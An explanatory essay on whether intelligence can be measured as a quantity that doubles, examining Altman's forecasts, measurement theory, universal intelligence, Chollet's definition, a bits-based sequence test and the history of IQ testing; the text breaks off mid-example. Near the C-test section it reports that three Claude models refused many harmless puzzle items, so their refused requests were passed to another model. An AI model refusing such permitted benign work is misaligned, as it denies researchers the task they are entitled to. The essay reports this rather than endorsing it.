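# Can intelligence be treated as a quantity that grows, and what does "creating intelligence" mean for AI forecasts?

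## Stating what is supposed to increase

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often treat intelligence as a quantity that a company can produce, sell by the unit and double on a schedule. Whether this makes sense depends on what the quantity is. That question belongs to both AI forecasting and measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent amounts.

On 26 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that a new version of Moore's law could start soon, in which the amount of intelligence in the universe doubles every 18 months. Moore's law is the observation, first made by the engineer Gordon Moore in 1965, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, usually quoted as 18 months or two years.

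*The father of ChatGPT proposed a new Moore's Law* (2023), a news report from early March, collected replies to Altman's statement, few of them kind. The computer scientist Grady Booch asked, in effect, what Altman was talking about, and his comment drew the most likes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, proposed his own version of the law, in which the hype around AI doubles every 18 months. A scientist at Meta found the statement too vague to take seriously. It was unclear what "intelligence" referred to and whether "universe" was meant literally.

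The Meta scientist's question is more useful than Marcus's joke, because nobody had named the thing to count in Altman's version of Moore's law. The original law can be checked by counting transistors. The same news report listed some candidates for Altman's version, including computing power, academic papers and patents. The doubling time in a forecast depends on which of these the forecaster uses as a stand-in for intelligence. The computation used to train a typical machine-learning model doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and every 6 months from 2010 to 2015. The yearly number of AI papers took roughly a decade to double, from 162,444 in 2010 to 334,497. Patent applications worldwide took fifteen years to double, from one million in 1995 to two million in 2010.

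### Level, price and stock

Altman has come back to the subject several times since, and his later statements are more specific. They are also about different things.

Sam Altman's February 2025 essay *Three Observations* stated that the intelligence of a single AI model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run ...". These resources are chiefly data and compute, the computing work done once to train the model and again whenever somebody uses it. The rule is based on scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training models of many sizes and plotting how their errors shrink as compute and data grow.

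People disagree about how reliable scaling laws are. In March 2026 Altman compared the discovery of deep learning, the technique behind current models, to the discovery of an element or of a fundamental property of physics. Earlier, in remarks reproduced on the blog New Savanna, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described scaling laws as empirical observations that hold for a while, as Moore's law did, and said that some scepticism about them is healthy. Marcus, in a *New York Times* article quoted by Mind Matters (2025), similarly called them "hypotheses based on historical trends".

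Whoever is right, the rule concerns the *level* of intelligence, meaning how capable one system is, regardless of how many copies are running. Researchers mostly estimate this level by scoring AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

In the same essay, Altman wrote that using AI of a given level gets about ten times cheaper each year. He compared this with Moore's law, which amounts to a factor of only 1.6 a year if the doubling time is 18 months. His example was the price per token (a small chunk of text that models read or write), which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over about sixteen months, that is a fall of about fortyfold a year, much faster than the tenfold he claimed.

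In June 2025 Altman predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* that as the production of data centres becomes automatic, the cost of intelligence should end up near the cost of electricity. He put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so with power at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a query would cost at least about three thousandths of a cent. A month later, in remarks that Fortune (2025) reported, he spoke of cutting the cost of "each unit of intelligence" more than tenfold a year for five years, or more than 100,000-fold in total.

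At an infrastructure summit held by the investment company BlackRock in Washington on 11 March 2026 (date from Lichtenberg (2026), *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*), Altman described a future in which intelligence is a utility and "people buy it from us on a meter". According to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he had said a minute or so earlier that OpenAI wants to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", an old energy industry slogan that he granted "didn't quite work". The two phrases conflict, because something too cheap to meter would not be sold on a meter. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* describes a hypothetical person who can't pay their intelligence bill.

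A simpler problem with the meter is that it would count tokens. Altman said the business "is going to look like selling tokens", and that the tokens may come from bigger or smaller models that do more or less reasoning. A token count can be exact and a good basis for a bill, but it doesn't measure the quality of the output.

At the same summit, Altman updated his cost figures. He said that getting the same answer to a hard problem had become about 1,000 times cheaper between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and GPT-5.4, its latest at the time. He said this had taken 16 months, or maybe a little longer.

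All of these claims are about the *price* of a fixed level of intelligence, not how much intelligence there is. The 2023 sentence is about the *stock* of intelligence, the total thinking capacity of all minds and machines together. So is a suggestion Altman made at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported him as suggesting that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could sit inside data centres than outside them. The Indian outlet The Core printed the sentence with its opening condition, "If we are right".

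*Three Observations* also makes a claim about the stock of intelligence, that anyone in 2035 should be able to marshal the intellectual capacity of everyone in 2025. A forecaster cannot use this claim without knowing whether Altman meant that everyone could do so at once, or that any one person could if the rest did not try. If all eight billion people could do so at once, the stock would have grown about eight-billion-fold in ten years, which is 33 doublings, or one about every three and a half months. The 2023 sentence implies growth by a factor of about 100 over the same ten years. If only one person at a time could do so, the stock would hardly need to more than double.

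Level, stock and price can each change with little or no change in the other two. A company that fills a new data centre with copies of last year's model adds to the stock but doesn't raise the level. A laboratory that finishes a better model, but can afford to run it on only a few machines, raises the level and barely changes the stock. Engineers who find a more efficient way to run an old model lower the price of its level, and whether the stock then grows depends on what customers do with the savings. Altman expects them to buy much more, which is plausible but does not follow from the lower price alone. Prices can also rise while the models remain just as capable. Altman warned in March 2026 that if the industry builds too little capacity, "the price gets really high" and AI goes to the rich.

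Falling token prices are poor evidence that the amount of intelligence in the world is doubling, and benchmark scores are not much better evidence.

### What kind of number each claim needs

The claims also differ in how strong a measurement scale they require. The standard vocabulary for these scales comes from the psychologist Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946).

An *ordinal scale* gives only an order. Places in a race are ordinal because they show who finished ahead of whom, but not by how much. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal. It is based on which materials can scratch which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* explain. Diamond is numbered 10 and corundum 9, but changing diamond's number to 500 would lose no information, because the order would stay the same.

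On an *interval scale*, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* illustrates why with a weather forecaster's example. If yesterday was 45 degrees Fahrenheit and today is 90, today seems twice as warm. The same temperatures in Celsius are 7.2 and 32.2 degrees, which differ by a factor of about four and a half, so the ratio depends on the choice of scale.

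A *ratio scale* adds a true zero, which gives "twice as much" a meaning. Four kilograms is twice the mass of two kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds. The temperatures of the same two days differ by about 9 per cent on the Kelvin scale, and that percentage is meaningful because the scale starts from absolute zero.

A total makes sense only for an *extensive quantity*, one that adds up when things are combined, and not every quantity on a ratio scale is extensive. Two one-kilogram bags of flour hold two kilograms in total, but mixing a litre of water at 40 degrees with another litre at 40 gives two litres at 40 degrees, not 80. Temperatures don't add up in kelvins either, although kelvins are on a ratio scale. The world therefore has no total amount of temperature, but temperature is still a legitimate quantity. Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, counts accepting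 such non-extensive quantities among the steps by which science deepened its idea of measurement.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) sorts AI measures in the same way. A model's rank on a leaderboard is ordinal. A capability score inferred by a statistical model from many test results would be on an interval scale, with an arbitrary zero. Training time, energy use and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) have true zeros, so ratios between their values are meaningful. These ratio-scale measures all describe inputs or size, not capability.

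Altman's claim about price needs a less demanding measure of intelligence than his other claims do. To check that a given level of intelligence gets ten times cheaper each year, one needs to know which models are at least as good as, say, GPT-4, and what the cheapest of them costs. A ranking of models is enough, because "ten times" applies to dollars, which have a clear zero. But Perrier points out that one system may beat another on some tasks and lose on others, and then no single ranking holds for all the tasks. Altman's March 2026 version of the claim avoids this difficulty by holding a hard problem and its answer constant, which requires no scale of intelligence. His phrase "each unit of intelligence", however, presupposes a unit that nobody has defined.

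Altman's rule puts a model's level of intelligence on an interval scale because it uses a logarithm. If one model used 10²⁴ computing operations and its successor used 10²⁶, the base-ten logs are 24 and 26, a rise of about 8 per cent. If we change the unit and count operations in batches of 10²², the logs become 2 and 4, and the level has "doubled". Only the difference, 2, is the same both times. So under this rule one can say that the next model will be as big a step up as the last one, but calling one model "twice as intelligent" as another has no meaning.

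The rule also fits badly with a level that doubles. If resources double every 18 months, their logarithm rises by the same amount each time. For the logarithm to double every 18 months, the resources must be squared each time. A programme that starts at 100 units of compute would need 10,000 units after 18 months, 10⁸ after three years and 10¹⁶ after four and a half. Read charitably, the 2023 sentence must therefore be about the stock, not the level.

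That is the most demanding interpretation. "Doubles" requires a ratio scale, and "the amount in the universe" requires an extensive quantity, so that a physicist's intelligence can be added to a data centre's. The claim about 2028 has the same requirements, since it compares the total inside data centres with the total outside.

Intelligence might still be measurable on a ratio scale. Hardness is an encouraging precedent, since the Mohs scale gives only an order but later tests such as the Vickers test put hardness on a ratio scale. Some researchers are trying to do the same for AI. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates how demanding tasks are on scales with an absolute zero, intended so that a task at level 6 is twice as demanding as one at level 3. However, the rubrics behind the ratings are ordinal and run from 0 to 5, and part of the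 justification for treating them as more than ordinal is that researchers commonly do this with scales of five or more levels. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes measuring in bits, the unit of information, which have a true zero and can be added. It also objects that one can stretch inferred capability scores by any increasing function and fit the test results equally well, so the scores would give only an order.

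Both proposals concern the zero and the unit of a scale for intelligence, but neither settles whether intelligence is extensive, meaning that the amounts in separate systems add up. Two copies of one model, each with the same score in bits, have the same knowledge and make much the same mistakes, so it is far from obvious that the pair should score double. Whether anything in the real stock of intelligence doubles is a separate question.

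The easiest part of Altman's claim to fix is "in the universe", which over 18 months can only mean "on Earth". A co-founder of the phone maker OnePlus replied to him in 2023 that the claim might hold on Earth, but who knows who else is out there. If there are other minds, nobody knows the total or could notice it doubling, and if there are none, the total for the universe is the same as the total for Earth. Some people do mean the whole universe. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, conjectured that our intelligence could saturate it within 300 years if the speed of light proves not to be a limit.

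With that correction, Altman's sentence means that the total thinking capacity of all minds and machines on Earth, measured in some unit, will soon be doubling every 18 months. The unit is still missing, and finding one requires a definition of intelligence as a quantity.

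## Choosing a definition under which intelligence has amounts

Most definitions of intelligence are useless for forecasting because they don't give it a numerical value. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined it as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", which Legg and Hutter (2007) criticized in *Universal Intelligence* because "abstract thinking" still has to be defined. A forecast about doubling needs a definition that gives each system a score with the same meaning from year to year, which few are designed to provide.

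### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed a large collection of definitions into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this statement into a formula.

An agent, in their sense, is anything that takes in the history so far and picks the next action. An environment answers each action with an observation and a reward. Almost any game, test or job fits this form. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

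The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate.

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ over its lifetime. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1. The usual alternative is to discount future rewards at a fixed rate, but any fixed rate limits how far ahead the agent has reason to plan, and a limit that is fine for tic-tac-toe is too short for chess.

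K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves with every extra bit of program. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter chose to give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that IQ tests rely on the same principle. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

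Some of the results are sensible. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, a complex environment with a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every possible environment before each move, scores highest. No program can compute K in general, so nobody can build AIXI or compute an agent's exact score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore estimates the score.

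A forecast of repeated doubling doesn't fit this score, because the score has a ceiling. The weights add up to at most 1, and no environment gives more than 1 in reward, so no agent can score above 1. An agent that scores 0.3 can double its score only once, to 0.6. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call it natural to choose the weights so that an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. With those weights, even AIXI is less than twice as intelligent as the random agent.

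Under this definition, a level of intelligence can't keep doubling every 18 months, however much AI improves. This doesn't imply that AI progress will stall. Exam marks also have a maximum, and a mark of 60 per cent doesn't imply that the student can't learn much more.

### The choice of reference machine

The formula also doesn't specify the reference machine, and the ranking of agents can depend on which one is chosen. Suppose only two environments exist, a maze with weight 1/2 and a card game with weight 1/4. Agent A scores 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, while Agent B scores 0.3 in the maze and 0.9 in the card game.

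A's total is 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.45, and B's is 1/2 × 0.3 + 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.375, so A is more intelligent. If we use another reference machine, on which the card game has the shorter program, the two weights change places. A's total falls to 0.30 and B's rises to 0.525, so B is now more intelligent, although neither agent has changed. This reversal requires changing the length of each program by only one bit.

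The choice of machine matters less for Kolmogorov complexity. Any machine can imitate any other if it first runs a translator program, so switching machines changes a string's complexity by no more than the translator's length, which is a small correction for very long strings. In the formula for universal intelligence, however, complexity is in the exponent, so a translator of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰. Legg and Hutter knew that this could reverse the ranking of two agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple.

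Eight years later Hutter and Jan Leike showed how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any fixed behavior that a computer can carry out, there is a machine on which it earns almost the highest possible score. If that behavior is doing nothing, the machine can be chosen to give a very short program, and so nearly all the weight, to an environment that behaves normally until the agent does something and then gives zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter also proved that a version of AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

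Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. An earlier attempt looked for the machines that others can imitate most easily, and ended in a proof that the calculation has no solution. Admitting only machines with short translators doesn't help much either, because one of the rigged machines can imitate an ordinary one with about ten extra bits, and somebody still has to pick the machine on which to measure the translators.

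The result still stands. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites it and adds that AIXI does better with extra exploration. That improves the agent, but the score still depends on the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the weights for a different reason. It supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but finds no merit in the appeal to Occam's razor.

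Even without any rigging, very simple environments dominate the total, because an environment whose program is 20 bits longer than another's counts about a millionth as much. Most of what people would pay an AI system to do is not simple. Anyone forecasting universal intelligence would therefore have to publish the reference machine with the forecast and explain why the score matters.

### Skill for the experience spent

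François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle benchmarks, argues that skill is only the output of intelligence. A developer who can supply unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can make a system highly skilled at any task, even if the system can hardly cope with anything new. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". A system is more intelligent if it gains more skill from the same experience and priors (the knowledge it starts with), and tasks count for more the more they differ from what it has met before.

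*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the definition as speed of learning divided by experience, knowledge and built-in structure. Suppose two programs with the same starting knowledge learn a card game to the same standard, one after 100 practice games and the other after 10,000. They are equally skilled, but by this definition the first is far more intelligent. If the slower program then plays ten times as many practice games and its skill rises by a tenth, its skill per game falls to about a ninth of what it was. The full definition uses algorithmic information theory instead of plain division, but the measure moves in the same direction.

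More compute therefore need not mean more intelligence. Compute isn't a term in the fraction, but experience is, and developers use compute largely to put more experience through a model. This definition also changes how to read Altman's rule that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources. To the extent that those resources are training data, the rule describes a system that gains less and less skill from each new example.

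Legg and Hutter had considered definitions that include efficiency and thought they were either superfluous or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argued, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. This argument is persuasive about brain size and computing power, but less so about experience. Their own score also favours fast learners, since a slow learner misses rewards while it learns. Legg and Hutter disagree more sharply with Chollet about knowledge that an agent has from the start, which their formula credits in full and his counts against the agent.

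An older form of the dispute is over whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid. *Universal Intelligence* treats the answer as depending on how long the agent may learn before being judged. Comparing a newly trained AI model with a professional who has thirty years' experience requires the same choice of learning time.

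The AI researcher LeCun leans towards the child. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he argued in 2026 that today's language models are not intelligent, because real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, however, accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it.

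Under Chollet's definition, intelligence also can't keep doubling forever. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a more recent post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet wrote that increasing it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, and that at some point the ball is already pretty round. Towell calls the post mostly wrong but agrees that intelligence is not a quantity like height.

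The definition also has a practical problem, because the ARC scores that forecasts cite are not the ratio it defines. People designed most of the puzzles by hand and set their difficulty by how well humans do on them. José Hernández-Orallo, who works on AI evaluation in Cambridge and Valencia, says the formal theory is not used in the test.

### A test that counts in bits

Hernández-Orallo published an attempt to close that gap in October 2026. *Artificiality's First Exam* describes his C-test ONE, in which models continue sequences like those in IQ tests. Each sequence has a difficulty in bits that doesn't depend on how many people or models can solve it.

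The difficulty is a version of Levin complexity, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it counts a program's running time as well as its length:

Kt = length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it takes)

with the minimum taken over all programs that give the right answer. The sum has a concrete meaning. A systematic search through all possible programs, which gives the shorter ones more time, finds the answer within about 2^Kt steps. One extra bit of difficulty stands for twice as much searching.

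The reference machine is new, and it is a language model. The programs are descriptions, mostly in plain English, and the model runs them by reading them. A program's length measures how improbable its wording is under the model, given the sequence the model has just read. A word with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits, because 2³ is 8. The number of steps is the number of tokens the model writes on the way to the answer. The search for the description with the lowest difficulty covers only a limited set of candidates, so each difficulty found is an upper bound.

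One of the test's items begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and interleaves Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. The main reference machine, an open model called Qwen3-14B, was given 13 terms. Those terms include only four tastes, so without a hint it returned to "sweet" where "umami" belonged. The hint "basic tastes" didn't help. With the hint "5 basic tastes", which takes 31.6 bits, the model answered correctly after 1,184 tokens of reasoning. Adding the base-2 logarithm of 1,184, which is 10.2, gives the item a difficulty of 41.8 bits.

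Of 151 sequences, 51 passed all the checks with this reference machine. Hernández-Orallo gave those 51 to twelve models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5 nano, four Claude models, four Gemini models and two small open ones. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate drops to one half. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash had an ability of 143 bits.

The correlation between an item's difficulty and the models' success on it was −0.79, where −1 would mean that harder items always had lower success rates. For the ten models that also have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks, the correlation between ability and ECI score was +0.76. These are good results for an inexpensive test with a small reference machine. The theory may not fully explain them, though, because the number of characters in each rule as first written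 already has a correlation of −0.68 with the models' success.

Both figures are rank correlations, which use only the order of the items and the models, so neither supports the claim that the bits form a ratio scale. Squaring every difficulty, for example, would leave the −0.79 unchanged.

If the bits form a ratio scale, changing the reference machine only changes the unit, so it should multiply every model's ability by the same factor and add nothing. Hernández-Orallo tests this in an appendix with three reference machines. Abilities measured with the weaker Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times as large as those measured with Qwen3-14B. The straight lines he fitted between pairs of machines had intercepts 7, 1 and 3 bits from zero, which is within the margin of error.

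This evidence is encouraging but limited, and he writes that the check was "not set as a research question". It uses twelve models, two of which score near zero with every machine and so help fix the position of the lines there. When he leaves those two out, the lines still fit but the margins of error widen. No theorem predicts a constant factor, because the general result about switching machines concerns an added constant. The zero point also depends on the reference machine. An item scores close to zero when Qwen3-14B can continue it without a hint, as it could for 15 of the 51, so a score near zero does not mean an absence of intelligence.

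Even if the scale holds up, a forecaster who predicts that AI will be "twice as intelligent" has to specify whether the ability in bits doubles or the search effort does. C-test ONE has no built-in ceiling, so an ability of 143 bits could in principle double to 286. Each additional bit doubles the search required, so problems at the new level would take about 10⁴³ times as much blind search as problems at the old one. If only the search effort doubles, the ability rises from 143 bits to 144. The present test could hardly measure a rise to 286 bits, because only three of its items are harder than that.

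The test is also limited to sequences, in English and mostly from Western culture. If a list isn't built into the reference machine, the description has to spell it out, so an item can look hard even though models that have learned the list find it easy. An item can also look easy when it is hard. A rule that takes the first byte of a cryptographic hash fits in one line, but nobody could infer it from the numbers it produces. Such items stay out of the test only because the reference machine can't run the rule. Three of the Claude models also refused so many items that Hernández-Orallo used versions that pass refused requests to another model. For Claude Fable 5.1, the other model seems to have written about two fifths of the replies.

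### Whether there is anything to measure

Some people think any attempt to define intelligence as a quantity rests on a mistake. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and accused him of a category error. The Decoder reported the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

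Whether humans have general intelligence depends on what "general" covers. They may not have it if the term means doing well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter noted that much of the brain is specialised for handling input from the human senses, and wondered whether people would even beat some learning algorithms on their measure. Humans obviously qualify if "general" means doing well at a wide range of things that people care about, and a machine might too. Forecasters can avoid this dispute by listing the tasks they mean.

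Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind at Central European University in Vienna, has a more radical objection. Interviewed by Arnold (2026) in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he said that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. People can think or act intelligently or unintelligently, but intelligence is not a further thing inside them whose nature science could discover. Someone who is poor at mathematics may have a sharp insight into other people, and we call that intelligence too. He considers it a narrow stipulation to reserve the word for performance on IQ tests. So no single scale could rank all organisms and machines, from a bacterium to a distinguished philosopher. He concluded that there is no such thing as superintelligence or the singularity, because both rest on an ill-defined concept.

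The first part of this is hard to dispute, and the definitions above support it. Legg and Hutter may rate a machine that knows a great deal above one that learns quickly, while Chollet may do the opposite. No experiment could settle who is right, because they disagree about what should count as intelligence.

But an evaluative concept can still have useful measures. "Safe" is an evaluative word, and engineers still count deaths per billion kilometres travelled, which is useful even though it doesn't capture everything people mean by safety. Crane accepts that there is a real question about what human cognitive capacities are. His argument works against anyone who talks about "the amount of intelligence" as if it had a natural unit, but not against a forecaster who defines intelligence as the score on a particular test.

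His last step, from the missing scale to the impossibility of superintelligence, is the weakest. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to a similar objection. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence isn't a simple scalar quantity, that more hardware may not always make AI smarter, and that smarter AI may not always be more powerful. But animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, they argue, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees and have been to the moon. They think AI could get similarly far ahead of humans.

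This reply requires only a ranking of systems on each task, not a numerical scale. One system *dominates* another on a set of tasks if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. In the example of the maze and the card game, neither A nor B dominates the other, so the weights could decide which came first. If a third agent, C, scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.95 in the card game, it beats both A and B in both environments and comes first under any choice of weights or reference machine. Rescaling the scores on each task doesn't change this, as long as higher scores remain higher.

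Dominance depends on the list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all the environments a computer could simulate, because for every agent there is some environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes any agent that acts differently. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares AIXI with Google's self-driving system. AIXI starts with no information about roads, so nobody would want to ride in a car it drove, but it would do better than Google's system in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

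The same goes for chimpanzees, which climb trees better than people do. Humans are far better than chimpanzees at mathematics, engineering and long-range planning, and those are the tasks that matter if the concern is who ends up in charge. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence can be a clear idea without a scale, provided somebody lists the tasks. Their comparison shows that large gaps can exist, but not how likely another one is or how soon it might come.

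Dominance also gives no amounts. C is better than A, but the definition doesn't make it twice as good, so dominance can't support Altman's doubling. A forecaster could use dominance to predict that by a given date one AI system will match or beat the best human experts on each of 200 named tasks. That prediction would be false if the experts stayed ahead on even one task, so it may be wiser to forecast the number of tasks on which the system matches or beats them. That number can double from 50 to 100 and then to 200, but it can't go higher because the list has only 200 tasks.

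## Checking the scale against a century of mental testing

Psychologists were trying to put numbers on human intelligence long before AI companies talked about units of it. They found early on that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. More than a century later, they still disagree about whether test scores measure an amount of anything.

### What Spearman found

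For *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman tested how finely 24 children at a village school could distinguish tones, shades of light and weights, and three people graded the children's intelligence. Children with finer senses tended to be graded as more intelligent. All nine correlations between a grading and a sense were positive, and they averaged 0.38.

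Spearman thought the real relationship was much stronger, because errors in a test weaken its correlation with anything else. To correct for this, he divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of two others, which show how consistent each kind of measurement is when repeated. He checked the method by having a man and a woman shoot at numbered bands on a target. Their hits had a correlation of 0.52 with each other. The man's repeated attempts had a correlation of 0.74 and the woman's 0.36. The formula gives 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), which is almost exactly 1, as expected when both were aiming at the same bands.

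At the village school, the gradings correlated 0.55 with one another and the sense tests 0.25, so the corrected correlation between gradings and sense tests was 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1.02. Spearman concluded that what the gradings had in common was also what the sense tests had in common. But a correlation can't exceed 1, so the result also shows how rough the correction is with 24 children.

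His data from a preparatory school show how one common factor would work. Suppose each subject depends on the factor to some degree, called its loading, and otherwise only on things specific to that subject. The correlation between two subjects is then the product of their loadings. If Classics has a higher loading than English, its correlations with other subjects should all be higher by the same ratio. The correlation with telling tones apart was 0.66 for Classics and 0.54 for English, a ratio of 1.22. With musical talent, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.51, a ratio of 1.24. The ratios match less well when mathematics replaces English, at 1.47 and 1.24.

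Psychologists call the factor *g*, for "general", and extract it by finding the loadings that best reproduce the whole table of correlations. A person's *g* score is then a weighted average of their test scores, in which tests with high loadings count for more. Jensen (1984), a prominent defender of *g*, called a large *g* factor "merely a consequence" of the positive correlations among all cognitive tests. He added that researchers found other factors not long after Spearman's.

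This is good evidence that a single number can summarise much of how people differ on mental tests, but it doesn't establish units or a zero. Adding 50 marks to every child's Latin score, or doubling all the scores, doesn't change the correlations. Even moderately stretching the top of the scale usually changes them only a little. Correlations within one group of children also can't show growth, because they would stay the same if every child improved by the same amount.

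Spearman was cautious about what the factor is. He wrote of a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and left its nature for later work. He noted that two people's fortunes may rise and fall together because they own the same shares, while the weather may vary with sunspots through a more complicated interaction of forces. He considered this difference superficial, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to add up intelligence, because a pattern of interactions can't be totaled the way shares can.

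### From ranks to IQ

An IQ score describes how a person ranks against others of the same age. In the classical method, a test publisher gives the test to a large sample of people of that age and ranks their marks. It then converts each rank to the matching point on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Somebody who outscores 84 per cent of the sample gets 115, and somebody who outscores about 98 per cent gets 130.

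A person with an IQ of 140 has outscored about 996 people in 1,000, while a person with an IQ of 70 has outscored about 23. The first score is twice the second only because of how the scale is numbered. If the test's publisher had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would have scores of about 767 and 300, and the first would be more than two and a half times the second.

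Even the equal spacing of IQ points is a convention. Going from 100 to 115 means overtaking 34 per cent of the population, while going from 130 to 145 means overtaking about 2 per cent. The two steps count as equal only because the test's publisher chose to fit the scores to a bell curve. Many newer tests instead estimate ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, but their spacing depends on the curve that the statistical model assumes. The same is true of AI scores built with the same statistics.

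### Michell's objection

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, thinks the problem is more basic than the choice of numbers. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he argued that an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts are made up of smaller amounts of the same attribute. A length of five metres, for example, consists of a length of two metres and a length of three, combined in either order. Any amount then has a ratio to any other, and measuring an amount means finding its ratio to a unit.

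An attribute may lack this structure, so scientists have to test for it. With length, for example, they can check that a rod that exactly spans two shorter rods laid end to end still spans them after the two swap places. Michell therefore argues that scientists have to find out whether an attribute is a quantity before it makes sense to build an instrument to measure it. He accuses psychologists of skipping the first step.

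Gustav Fechner, who founded the measurement of sensation in 1860, treated each just noticeable difference between two stimuli as one unit of sensation and counted the units. Michell describes an experiment that could have shown Fechner was wrong. A listener hears three tones in order of loudness, A, B and C, and then three more, D, E and F. The listener judges the step from A to B equal to the step from D to E, and the step from B to C equal to the step from E to F. If differences in loudness add up, the listener must also judge the step from A to C equal to the step from D to F. Fechner never checked whether listeners do.

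In 1940 a British scientific committee considered whether anyone could measure sensations, and its members from outside psychology said that nobody had. Stevens, whose scale of loudness was their main example, replied in 1946 by redefining measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rule. Of the 44 books defining measurement that Michell found in a university's psychology library, 39 followed Stevens's formula and none gave the definition used in physics. The statistician Shalizi, in a review of Michell's book *Measurement in Psychology*, points out that Stevens's definition makes social security numbers measurements of people.

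Michell accepts temperature and density as quantities, even though they can't be physically combined like rods laid end to end, because there is indirect evidence for their quantitative structure. He criticizes psychologists for hardly looking for such evidence about intelligence.

### Evidence for a quantity without adding anything

The best-known way to look for quantitative structure is additive conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. It applies when two factors together produce a result that we can only rank.

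Suppose pupils solve puzzles with different kinds of help, and we can rank the results but not measure them. Ana with a verbal hint does at least as well as Ben with a picture. Ben with a worked example does at least as well as Carl with the verbal hint. If a result depends on ability plus help, then

Ana + verbal hint ≥ Ben + picture

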